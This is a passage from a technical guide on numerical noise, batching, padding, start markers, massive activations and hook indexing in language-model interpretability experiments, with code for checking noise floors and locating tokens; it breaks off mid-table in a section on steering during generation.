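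Testing a single combination of sequence length and batch size isn't enough to rule out numerical differences caused by batching. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared runs of a small Qwen model in bf16 at several sequence lengths and batch sizes. At 384 tokens, going from a batch of 1 to a batch of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions, but going from 1 to 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried made any difference, so someone who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that the model is batch-invariant.

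### How much rounding matters to a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to detect spam. Developers increasingly use probes to monitor deployed models, where the batch size and number format can differ from those used to train the probe. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how these differences affect the probe's classifications.

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, fp16 and bf16, and recorded the residual stream at four depths, both at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained 768 probes on activations from batches of 4 to classify film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not, and evaluated them on activations from the other configurations.

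Khatri measured the noise by running the same text twice and dividing the length of the difference between the two activation vectors by the length of one of them, $\|x_a - x_b\| / \|x_a\|$. When only the batch size changed, the medians at the last prompt token were as follows.

| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| fp16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | overflow |
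| bf16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |

bf16 is nearly eight times as noisy as fp16, which is what its three missing mantissa bits predict ($2^3 = 8$). Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly this factor in the logits of another model. For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly more than converting the model from fp32 to bf16 did (0.0049 against 0.0044). The exact zeros for Llama and Qwen may be specific to the hardware, because those two models' fp32 runs needed a larger GPU than the rest.

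At the prompt, this noise hardly affected the probes. Accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. In fp32, changing the batch size altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons, including those on generated tokens.

Probe verdicts were less stable on generated text. Rounding occasionally changes which token has the highest logit, and from then on the two runs process different text. In bf16, changing the batch size left a quarter of the examples with different tokens by the 20th generated token. At that position, 0.15% of verdicts changed where the recorded tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they had diverged. A monitor on generated text can therefore be unstable even if the probe is robust, because the serving setup affects the text the probe classifies.

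At the 20th token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but average accuracy moved by only 0.31 points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Experiments on activations can miss changes in the same way if they report only an average over prompts.

When Gemma ran in fp16, its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest finite value the format can represent, and every recorded value from the middle of the network onward was NaN, including all the logits. The software still chose tokens from the NaN logits, and the activations at block 3, near the start of the network, remained finite. An experiment on early layers alone would have collected normal-looking activations from meaningless generated text, so a check for non-finite values has to cover the logits as well as the layer under study.

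Khatri's result is good evidence that rounding is harmless to probes like these on a fixed input. But the tasks were fairly easy, with probe accuracy at the prompt between 85% and 99%, so most examples probably lay far from the decision boundary. A safety monitor tuned to raise very few false alarms may have more borderline cases, and Khatri expects such probes to be more sensitive to rounding. The study also tested batches only up to 16, which is small for a production server.

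### When rounding is most of the measurement

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, found a case where rounding made up most of the result. The study merges models by adding together the weight changes from two separate rounds of fine-tuning. To find out how much the two changes interact inside a block, Zhu gave the same input to four versions of the block, with neither change, with A, with B and with both, and combined the outputs:

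$$G = F_{AB} - F_{A} - F_{B} + F_{0}$$

If the effects of A and B add up, $G$ is zero. For merged versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B in bf16, a summary of $G$ over all layers was between 0.0101 and 0.0116 in every condition, whatever the model had been fine-tuned on, so it looked like a constant of the architecture. With the blocks computed in fp32, the range was 0.0012 to 0.0040, and one pair of tasks gave nearly twice the value of the other. Zhu concludes that 75–90% of the bf16 measurement was round-off. The bf16 and fp32 versions of $G$ also pointed in largely different directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.15–0.24.

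Suppose the four outputs are 100.9, 100.6, 100.4 and 100.2, so that $G = 100.9 - 100.6 - 100.4 + 100.2 = 0.1$. In bf16 they become 101, 100.5, 100.5 and 100, and $G$ is 0. If the last output is 100.3 instead, the true $G$ is 0.2, but the bf16 value is 0.5. In both cases each output is accurate to within 0.2%, but the error in $G$ is at least as large as $G$ itself.

In general, if $x$ has a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the relative error this causes in a difference is about

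$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{|x|}{|x - y|}$$

Rounding a value to bf16 can change it by up to about 0.4%. If two activations differ by 1%, a 0.4% error in one of them is 40% of the difference.

Cancellation can also occur within a single step of the model. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote attention in a small image classifier to use squares instead of products. The rewrite is mathematically exact, but it computes a small result by subtracting large sums of squares. When they rounded each of those sums to bf16 before subtracting, the error was 57%. Subtracting within each term before summing reduced the error to 14%, and rescaling the inputs as well reduced it to 2.7%. All three versions are mathematically equivalent and use the same number format.

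Logits can lose information in the same way when they all share a large constant, even though the constant doesn't change the softmax output. Suppose two logits are 3.2 and 3.0, which bf16 stores as different numbers. If the model adds 100 to every logit, they should be 103.2 and 103.0, but bf16 stores both as 103 and the difference becomes 0. Converting the stored logits to fp32 afterwards doesn't recover the difference, so the researcher has to convert the final residual vector and the unembedding matrix to fp32 before multiplying them.

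Khatri's and Zhu's findings are compatible because their measurements differ greatly in how sensitive they are to noise. A probe's classification changes only if noise moves the example across the decision boundary, and 1% noise rarely does that when the classes are well separated. Zhu's $G$ is the small remainder after nearly everything cancels, so even small noise is large relative to it.

In Khatri's data, changing the batch size in bf16 changed 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1% of the model's choices of next token. The model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that all 62 token changes in one fp16 experiment occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small.

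Rounding is therefore fairly unlikely to explain the result when a patch restores three quarters of a behaviour, but a claim that one head restores 2% and another 3% needs much more care.

### Near-ties in mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which replace the MLP in a block with a set of MLPs called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and the model runs only the top few and adds their outputs to the residual stream.

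Routing in a mixture-of-experts model can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one. Suppose a router runs the two highest-scoring experts, and the second and third have scores of 2.013 and 2.010. An upstream rounding difference of 0.005 can swap them. The block's output then changes by the difference between the two experts' outputs, which is unrelated to the size of the original error. The next block receives a noticeably different input, and its router may also choose different experts.

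TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports that for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the absolute errors between its half-precision logits and those of the original implementation had a standard deviation of around 0.002. The page recommends using a more precise format and leaving the weights unprocessed. But you can't tell from a single standard deviation whether every token had a small error or a few tokens had large errors because they went to a different expert.

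It would be more informative to record which experts each run selected and report the differences separately for tokens whose experts matched and tokens whose experts changed, much as Khatri did for matching and diverged text. Rounding is enough to explain the large differences if they all occur on tokens that changed experts and had nearly tied router scores. It probably isn't enough if large differences also occur on tokens whose experts matched.

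### Measuring the noise floor and repeating the run in fp64

The noise floor is the difference that rounding alone produces in a given setup, so researchers should measure it in the same setup as their experiment. To measure it, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty run each sequence twice alone and then once in a batch, and compare the logits of the same tokens across the three runs.

The two solo runs should match exactly. In the valid runs, repeating the solo run never changed the top token. If the outputs differ, something other than batch size is varying, perhaps a dropout layer that is still active or a hook left over from an earlier run. If they match, the difference between the solo run and the batched run gives the noise floor.

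Zhu adds a check for quantities that involve cancellation. The code shifts each stored activation by half a step of its number format, carries these shifts through the formula in fp64, and marks a layer as uninterpretable if its result is below the resulting floor. An early version of this check failed because fp32 rounding silently turned the floor into zero, so a floor of exactly zero is worth investigating.

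A measured floor shows whether rounding could explain a discrepancy. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide to comparing TransformerBridge with the original Hugging Face model, recommends repeating both runs in fp64 to find out whether it does. Because fp64 has 29 more mantissa bits than fp32, rounding errors should shrink by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while an error in the formula, such as a missing scale factor, stays the same size.

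```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    name, device="cpu", dtype=torch.float64)
hf = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, torch_dtype=torch.float64, attn_implementation="eager")
print((bridge(ids) - hf(ids).logits).abs().max())
```

If the largest difference was 0.00003 in fp32 and falls to about 10⁻¹³ in fp64, it was rounding. If it stays at 0.00003, there is a bug. A result in between can still be rounding, because some Hugging Face modules convert their inputs to fp32 internally, whatever format the researcher requests. The difference might then shrink only to the level of fp32 rounding in those modules.

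The test needs eight bytes per parameter, or 64 GB for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. It only has to run once on a short prompt, so a CPU will do. Because it compares two implementations, it can't detect a mistake that both share.

TransformerLens also gives rules of thumb for the largest absolute difference between the bridge and the Hugging Face model in a single forward pass.

| Setup | Expected from rounding |
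|---|---|
| fp32, eager attention | Usually below 0.00005; suspicious from 0.0001 |
| fp32, fused attention | Below 0.0005 |
| bf16, eager attention | Below 0.01 |

The bridge's position-encoding bug, described earlier, changed the attention output by about 0.005. By these rules, that is well above the rounding floor in fp32 but would count as rounding error in bf16. This is a good reason to compare implementations in fp32 even if the experiment will run in bf16.

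The thresholds come from experience with one codebase, and an absolute threshold can't suit every model. For example, bf16 logits between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart, so a single rounding step would exceed the 0.01 threshold and count as a bug. For values of that size, it makes more sense to measure the difference in steps of the format or relative to the size of the activations.

### Finding the component where the runs diverge

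Once the fp64 test points to a bug, the next step is to find the first component whose output differs. TransformerLens recommends putting both models in fp32 with eager attention, turning off dropout, and calling `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` so that weight processing can't be the cause. The first prompt should be a single token, followed by prompts of 5 to 10 tokens and then longer ones.

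A single-token prompt narrows the search because the token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 whatever the queries and keys are, so a discrepancy has to come from somewhere else, such as the embedding, the values, the normalisation or the MLP. For the same reason, this test can't detect an error in position encoding, the first cause on TransformerLens' list, so the longer prompts are still needed.

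One cached run is enough to compare all the layers:

```python
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)
ref = hf(ids, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
for i in range(n_layers - 1):
    diff = cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post"] - ref[i + 1]
    print(i, diff.abs().max().item())
```

The loop skips the last block because the final hidden state often comes back already normalised, as Ruscio and Thompson found, so comparing it would show a mismatch that isn't a bug.

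Rounding errors tend to grow slowly with depth. In Khatri's study, the difference at the prompt grew by a median of about 1% per block. So if the differences after the first four blocks are 0.000001, 0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.004, the bug is almost certainly in the fourth block. The researcher can then compare the queries, keys, values, attention output and MLP output within that block. In a mixture-of-experts model, a change of expert can also cause a sudden jump, so the researcher needs to check the expert selections first.

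TransformerLens lists the usual causes with the most frequent first. They apply to almost any reimplementation of a model.

| What differs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Logits wrong everywhere, but queries, keys and values close | Wrong base or scaling in the position encoding |
| Attention output drifts, but queries, keys and values match | Wrong number of key and value heads, or heads split wrongly |
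| Embeddings and first layer | Missing embedding scale (Gemma, T5) |
| Residual stream off by a constant factor | Missing offset in the RMSNorm weights |
| Logits flat or at extremes | Missing cap on the logits |
| Attention puts all its weight on one token | Missing cap on the attention scores |
| Tiny differences after normalisation | Wrong epsilon |
| First MLP wrong, but its gate matches | Gated MLP wired as an ordinary one |
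| Drift connected with biases | Code assumes biases that the model lacks |
| Drift only in compatibility mode | Hook points that need special handling in some architectures |

The second cause is easy to introduce because many recent models have fewer key and value heads than query heads, so several query heads share each key and value head. Code that assumes equal numbers may match queries with the wrong keys. The caps are functions such as $c \cdot \tanh(z/c)$, which keep a score $z$ between $-c$ and $c$. Omitting a cap changes small scores little and large scores a lot, so the model can look right on some prompts and wrong on others.

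The wrong epsilon is the bug that most resembles rounding error. Epsilon is a tiny constant, often 0.00001 or 0.000001, that keeps a normalisation from dividing by zero. Its name varies between model configs, so code can easily fail to find it and use a default instead. The resulting difference may be no bigger than fp32 rounding error, but unlike rounding error, it doesn't shrink in fp64.

If the models match with `no_processing=True` but drift in ordinary compatibility mode, the fault is probably in the weight processing. Each processing step described earlier has its own setting, as does an additional step that folds the value biases. Switching the steps on one at a time shows which one introduces the drift.

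### What to compute in fp32, and how to report a small effect

A small model such as GPT-2 is simplest to run entirely in fp32. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 32 GB for its fp32 weights alone, so researchers usually run larger models in bf16 and use fp32 only for the steps where precision matters most.

Differences between nearly equal quantities are the strongest candidates for fp32. When comparing two versions of a block, converting only the stored inputs or outputs isn't enough. Zhu kept the same input and recomputed the block in fp32, which takes far less compute than running the whole model in fp32. Logit differences also benefit, as long as the conversion happens before the unembedding.

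Averages over a dataset also need fp32 or better. A running total in bf16 stops growing once each new term is less than half the gap between neighboring bf16 values, just as adding 0.2 repeatedly left the entry of 100 unchanged. Gradients have their own precision problems.

Matrix products in fp32 may not use all 23 mantissa bits. Some NVIDIA GPUs can speed them up with TF32, a format that keeps only 10 mantissa bits of each input. Zhu turned TF32 off for all the main experiments, and anyone relying on fp32 for precision should do the same.

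A patching result should include the noise floor in the same units as the effect. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's bf16 runs, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed the gap between the top two logits by at least 0.375 at about one position in a thousand. In the earlier worked example, where the clean and corrupted logit differences were 3 and −3, a shift of 0.375 would change the restored share by $0.375 / 6 \approx 0.06$. If the baselines were 0.5 apart, the cutoff that Datta and colleagues used, it would change the share by 0.75. The corresponding shift in fp32 was 0.000055, which would change the share by about 0.0001 with baselines 0.5 apart.

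Averaging over prompts reduces the noise if the errors are independent, but they may not be, since rounding at a fixed shape repeats exactly. It's safer to rerun the whole experiment at another batch size and see how far the averaged result moves. This check needs at least two quite different batch sizes, because some shapes happen to give identical results.

A report might then read: "Patching this head restores a share of 0.08. Changing the batch size from 4 to 16 moved the average by at most 0.003 and any single prompt by at most 0.05." It should also give the number format, the type of attention, the GPU and the software versions, since the noise floor depends on all of them. If the effect had been 0.002, it would be accurate to write that the experiment couldn't detect an effect, which is a weaker claim than that the head has no effect.

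## How do you make sure a batched experiment acts on the right token?

Batching can make an experiment act on the wrong token, which can cause a much larger error than rounding. A batch is a rectangular grid of tokens, so when prompts differ in length, the software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens ("pads"). The fourth token of a prompt may then no longer be at index 3, and code that looks for it there reads or edits another token without raising an error.

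### Three prompts in one batch

If each word is one token and there is no start marker, the prompts "Mary gave milk to", "Mary gave cold milk to" and "Yesterday Mary gave some cold milk to" have 4, 5 and 7 tokens.

| Padding side | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (or −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Mary | gave | milk | to | pad | pad | pad |
| Right | Mary | gave | cold | milk | to | pad | pad |
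| Left | pad | pad | pad | Mary | gave | milk | to |
| Left | pad | pad | Mary | gave | cold | milk | to |
| Either | Yesterday | Mary | gave | some | cold | milk | to |

In Python, index −1 selects the last column, which contains "to" in every row with left padding but a pad in two of the three rows with right padding. With right padding, an experiment meant to read the model's prediction therefore mostly reads its output at pads. Index 3 selects "to", "milk" and "some" with right padding, and "Mary", "gave" and "some" with left padding.

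The attention mask makes it possible to find the intended token. As Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains, it is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which positions are padding. The first prompt's mask is 1111000 with right padding and 0001111 with left padding. If a row has length $T$ and its mask contains $n$ ones, token $k$ of the prompt (counting from 0) is at

$$\text{index} = \begin{cases} k & \text{right padding} \\ T - n + k & \text{left padding} \end{cases}$$

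The last token is therefore at $n-1$ with right padding and $T-1$ with left padding. The code in the blog post *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) uses the sum of the mask minus 1, which is correct only for right padding. On the left-padded batch, that formula gives 3, 4 and 6, which are "Mary", "cold" and "to". The following version works for both sides:

```python
n = mask.sum(dim=1)
last = (torch.arange(mask.shape[1]) * mask).argmax(dim=1)
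first = last - n + 1
h = resid[torch.arange(len(n)), first + k]
```

Here `k` can be a single number or one number per row. To select the name in all three prompts, `k` would be 0, 0 and 1.

### What the mask does to pads

The attention mask stops real tokens from attending to padding tokens. It is essential with left padding, because the padding comes before every real token. A decoder-only model doesn't need the mask for this purpose with right padding, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

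The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) relies on this difference. HookedTransformer builds a mask only if the tokenizer's padding side is set to left, the researcher supplies a mask, or the run uses a KV cache. Because it checks the tokenizer's setting rather than the tokens, the model treats the pads as text if a researcher passes in left-padded token ids while the setting is "right".

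In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 pads before each prompt, marked them as real tokens instead of masking them, and compared the activations with those from the unpadded prompt. Similarity dropped substantially in four of ten chat models, including both Llama 2 models, while the Gemma models were fairly resistant. The refusal direction, a steering vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts, drifted in much the same way, so a missing mask can distort a steering vector when it is computed.

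Even with a correct mask, the model computes a full set of activations at each pad, and a cache stores them with the rest. In the example batch, 5 of the 21 residual vectors at every layer belong to pads. If the real tokens average 2 along some direction and the pads average 10, the mean over the whole grid is $(16 \times 2 + 5 \times 10)/21 \approx 3.9$. If a probe or SAE were trained on the whole grid, pads would make up nearly a quarter of its data.

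Indexing with the mask, as in `resid[mask.bool()]`, keeps only the 16 real vectors. This also protects against library changes. In the Hugging Face forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user found that GPT-2's outputs differed between two releases only at masked positions. An average that included those positions would have changed with the upgrade.

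It's best to keep the attention mask that the tokenizer returns. Many models have no separate padding token, so researchers reuse the end-of-text token, which in GPT-2 is also the start marker. Code that rebuilds the mask by searching for the padding token's ID can then mask out real start and end markers.

### Position ids under left padding

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. In the left-padded batch, the first prompt's "Mary" is at index 3 but should still get the vector for position 0. The position ids tell the model which vector to use, and code can compute them from the mask:

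$$p_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j \le i} m_j - 1\Big)$$

For the mask 0001111, this gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The values at the pads don't matter.

If the library numbers the columns instead, the real tokens get positions 3 to 6. In the thread *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi put four pads before "Hello, my dog is cute" and supplied a correct mask. GPT-2 then repeated the word "hello" instead of continuing with a sentence about a puppy. A reply identified the missing position ids as the cause.

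Hugging Face's `generate` function derives position ids from the attention mask, a fix its author describes in *Batch generation with GPT2*. Direct calls to the model generally have not done this, and activation caching usually relies on direct calls. The cached activations can therefore be wrong even when the generated text is sensible, so it's safest to pass `position_ids` explicitly.

Most newer models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

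$$(R_i q)^\top (R_j k) = q^\top R_{j-i}\, k$$

The score depends on position only through the distance $j-i$, so shifting a whole prompt by three positions changes only the rounding. The shift matters if it differs between tokens, for example when the prefill counts positions from the first real token but the decode passes count them from the start of the row. It also matters when you patch keys after the rotation, since a key copied from position 1 to position 4 keeps the angle for position 1.

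### Missing and doubled start markers

Many tokenizers put a beginning-of-sequence token before every text. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to attend to position 0 when no other token is relevant. According to the reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, off-by-one errors usually come from this setting.

TransformerBridge's `generate` accepts the same `prepend_bos` argument but doesn't apply it, and follows the tokenizer's default. If the tokenizer adds no start marker by default, "Mary" is at index 1 in an ordinary forward pass but at index 0 during generation, so a hook on index 1 edits "gave" during generation. Passing the same token ids to both functions avoids the mismatch. Batched generation from text also forces left padding, so indices from a right-padded forward pass no longer apply.

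The opposite error, a duplicate start marker, is common with chat models. Their chat template surrounds each turn with marker tokens and often begins with the start marker. If the code converts the conversation to text before tokenizing it, the tokenizer may add a second start marker, which shifts every later token by one position. Setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing prevents this. A quick check is to count the start markers among each row's unmasked tokens.

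Chat templates also change which token comes last. With the usual setting for generating a reply, the template adds tokens after the user's text to open the model's turn, so index −1 selects part of the template, perhaps a newline, rather than the user's last word. Many experiments read this position on purpose, but a researcher who wants the user's last word has to locate it separately.

Tokenizing part of a prompt separately causes related problems. *I blame the tokenizer* describes how Llama 2's tokenizer adds a start marker and a space before every string, including a suffix meant for the middle of a prompt. Even without special tokens, "hello" and " hello" have different token ids, so the tokens of two fragments may not match those of the joined text. It's safer to build the full string and tokenize it once.

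### Very large activations on first tokens

The first token usually has far larger activations than the other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary token at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced these massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and an early MLP then greatly amplifies a few entries. Later layers carry these values forward until blocks near the end cancel them. Full stops and newlines can also develop massive activations.

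In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, the largest activation was 3,818. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is 3,000 at the first token and 1 at every other token. Its average is 300.9 over a 10-token prompt and 250.9 over a 12-token prompt. If a researcher makes a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation of a set of 12-token prompts from that of a set of 10-token prompts, the difference in length shifts that entry by 50, whatever the prompts are about.

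Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance in middle-layer activations that lies along the first principal component. They repeated the measurement without the token at index 0, and then without any special tokens. These are the shares for texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without index 0 | Also without special tokens |
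|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping index 0 is enough for GPT-2 and for Llama with its start marker, but it barely helps for Qwen. For Gemma, with texts of up to 512 tokens, dropping index 0 left the share unchanged at 70.8%, while dropping special tokens cut it to 11.8%. This looks like the effect of left padding, which would usually put a pad at index 0 and the start marker further along. That explanation is inferred from the numbers, but it shows why "drop index 0" and "drop the first token" shouldn't be treated as the same instruction.

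Filtering by vector length doesn't depend on token position. In one early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, dropping tokens whose vectors were more than 5 times the median length removed 0.8% of tokens and cut the share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The filter should apply only to the stored data, not to the forward pass. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component along this direction in Qwen-2.5-7B with its average, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44.

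Massive activations also make SAE losses misleadingly low. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along one direction and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained fraction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for this direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) similarly found that on high-norm tokens, a standard SAE uses most of its active latents to detect the token's magnitude, which leaves few for its content.

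Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) SAEs avoid part of the problem by excluding start markers, end markers and padding from training. Anyone using these SAEs then has to exclude the same tokens. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the longest vectors, and it did slightly better than the standard one on ordinary tokens. But on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

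### Aligning clean and corrupted prompts

Activation patching requires matching positions in the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose the corrupted version of "Mary gave milk to" replaces "Mary" with "Bartholomew", which the tokenizer splits into three pieces. Index 1 is "gave" in the clean prompt but the middle piece of the name in the corrupted one, so patching by index would overwrite part of the name with the activation from "gave".

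The simplest remedy is to choose names that are single tokens in that context, including the leading space. This restricts the experiment to short, common names, so the result may not hold for rarer ones. Checking that the two lists of token ids differ only at the intended positions is a better test than comparing token counts, because a longer name and a missing adjective can leave the count unchanged.

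If the prompts have to differ in length, the code can match tokens by role, with a separate index in each prompt for the name, the verb and the final token. When a name is split into several tokens, researchers usually use the last one, since it is the only one of them that has attended to the whole name. But later tokens can still attend directly to the earlier pieces, so patching the last one may not replace all the information about the name. In a model with learned position embeddings, the patch also carries over the position vector from its source.

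Searching for a word's token can pick the wrong occurrence if the word appears more than once. TransformerLens' `get_token_position` returns the first match by default. In the earlier prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", it returns the position of the first "Mary", but the experiment patches the second. The function also accepts only strings that are a single token.

Character offsets solve both problems. Fast Hugging Face tokenizers can return the start and end character of each token, so a researcher can mark a word in the text and find every token that overlaps it:

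```python
enc = tok(texts, padding=True, return_offsets_mapping=True)

def tokens_for(row, start, end):
    spans = enc["offset_mapping"][row]
    return [i for i, (a, b) in enumerate(spans) if a < end and b > start]
```

In "Mary gave cold milk to", "cold" occupies characters 10 to 14 (the end is exclusive), and the function returns index 2 with right padding or 4 with left padding. The index needs no correction for padding because the list of offsets includes the pads. For chat prompts, the character positions have to refer to the text after the template is applied.

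### Padding, grouping by length or packing

Padding is convenient, but 5 of the 21 positions in the example batch are pads, and one very long prompt can make the waste much worse. For patching experiments, it is usually best to sort prompts into groups of equal length, which removes the pads and most of the mask and position problems. The code then has to restore the original order, and the clean and corrupted versions of a prompt should run at the same batch size to avoid rounding differences.

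Packing puts several texts one after another in a single row. The three prompts would fill 16 positions and start at indices 0, 4 and 9, so token $k$ of the third prompt would be at index $9+k$. Unless the mask separates the texts, "Yesterday" can attend to both earlier prompts. Learned position ids must also restart at each text. Inference servers flatten their batches in a similar way.

Packing works well for collecting large amounts of text for SAE training, but it changes how common first tokens are. Delisle and Tan evaluated one released SAE for Pythia-160M on separate 128-token chunks and on packed rows of 2,049 tokens. The SAE left 2.4% of the total variance unexplained on the chunks and 11.9% on the packed rows. Outside the dominant direction, however, the unexplained share fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. Reconstruction losses measured with different row lengths are therefore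 not comparable.

### Running each prompt alone and in the batch

The most useful test is to run each prompt alone, without padding, and compare its activations with those from the batch. In the code below, `residual` stands for a function that runs the model and returns the activations of the layer under study.

```python
for i, text in enumerate(texts):
    solo = tok(text, return_tensors="pt")
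    keep = batch["attention_mask"][i].bool()
    assert torch.equal(solo["input_ids"][0], batch["input_ids"][i][keep])
    a, b = residual(solo)[0], residual(batch)[i][keep]
    print(i, ((a - b).norm(dim=-1) / a.norm(dim=-1)).max().item())
```

The differences should be no larger than the noise floor. The code compares tokens one by one because a first token with massive activations would otherwise dominate the result. Near 3,000, neighbouring bf16 values are 16 apart, so one rounding step there is larger than many real errors at other tokens.

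The test has to include the shorter prompts, because the longest one has no padding and matches even when the mask is missing. If GPT-2's activations already differ before the first block, the position ids are probably wrong. If they first differ after the first attention layer, the mask is the more likely cause.

Testing one amount of padding isn't enough, because an error may appear only at certain lengths. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh tested a 282-token prompt containing an image on Google's Gemma 4 12B, with 13 different amounts of left padding. Twelve changed the next-token logits by at most about 0.7, which is plausible for bf16 rounding. The other, which added seven tokens, changed one logit by 40 and made an audio marker the model's top choice. The failure, which Google's staff reproduced, occurs only when the padded length is one more than a multiple of 32 (here, 289), and text-only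 prompts were unaffected. The generated text was still a fluent description of the image, so someone reading only the output might have attributed the change to chance.

The researcher should then repeat the comparison with the intervention switched on, since correct activations don't prove that the patch hits the right token. If patching "Mary" restores a share of 0.75 when the prompt runs alone and 0 in the batch, the index is probably wrong. These comparisons don't reveal errors present in both runs, such as a doubled start marker. To catch those, the researcher can decode and print each row's full token list with the selected token marked, which takes a few seconds for a handful of prompts.

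## How do you change activations while the model is generating text?

A token's index depends on which pass the model is running. An index that was right during the prefill can be wrong at the first decode pass, which handles only one new token. The KV cache also preserves the effects of earlier edits, so turning an intervention off doesn't fully undo it.

### What a hook receives at each pass

For a 12-token prompt in GPT-2 small, a hook on a block receives a tensor of shape (1, 12, 768) once and then (1, 1, 768) at every decode pass. These four lines all work during the prefill:

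```python
act[:, 7] += v    # decode: error, only index 0 exists
act[:, 7:] += v   # decode: selects nothing, changes nothing
act[:, 0] += v    # decode: steers every generated token
act[:, -1] += v   # decode: steers every generated token
```

Only the first line fails visibly. The second is meant to steer every position from 7 onward, but it steers only positions 7 to 11 of the prompt and none of the generated text, because its slice is empty during generation and Python allows empty slices. The third looks as if it edits only the first token.

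The fix is to count positions from the start of the text:

```python
seen = 0

def steer(module, inputs, output):
    global seen
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    pos = torch.arange(seen, seen + h.shape[1], device=h.device)
    seen += h.shape[1]
    h[:, pos >= 7] += v
```

The code has to reset the counter to 0 before each new text. Otherwise the second prompt starts at position 30 or so, and the hook steers all of it. Without a cache, the code has to reset the counter before each pass, because every pass contains the whole text. Each hook needs its own counter, because two hooks sharing one would advance it twice per pass. The counter gives column numbers, so with left padding the code has to add each row's number of pads to its token positions.

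Some code checks whether `h.shape[1] == 1` to detect decoding. This check mistakes the prefill of a one-token prompt for decoding, and it fails with generation methods that verify several new tokens in one pass.

The model predicts the first generated token at the last prompt position, so steering only generated tokens can't change it. If the measured answer is a single "yes" or "no", steering this way can't affect the result.

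### When cached and uncached generation agree

Without a cache, the model recomputes the whole text at every pass. The key of position $j$ in layer $l$, before any position rotation, is

$$k_j^{(l)} = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_j^{(l-1)}\big)$$

and the value has the same form. The residual vector $h_j^{(l-1)}$ depends only on the tokens up to $j$ and on any edits at those positions. If every position gets the same edit at every pass, recomputing a key gives exactly what the cache already holds. Cached and uncached generation then agree in exact arithmetic, although on real hardware they can round differently because their tensor shapes differ.

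An edit that subtracts the average over all positions breaks this condition, because the average changes as the text grows. A random edit also breaks it. For example, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers each token with a fixed probability. With a cache, the code makes one random draw per token. Without a cache, it would draw again for every earlier token at each pass, unless it stored the earlier results.

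### Steering the last position, and switching halfway

Suppose the prompt occupies positions 0 to 3 and the model generates tokens 4, 5 and 6. This takes three passes, since the model never has to process token 6. If a hook steers `h[:, -1]`, these are the positions whose steered activations influence each pass:

| Pass | Token produced | With cache | Without cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
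| 2 | 5 | 3, 4 | 4 |
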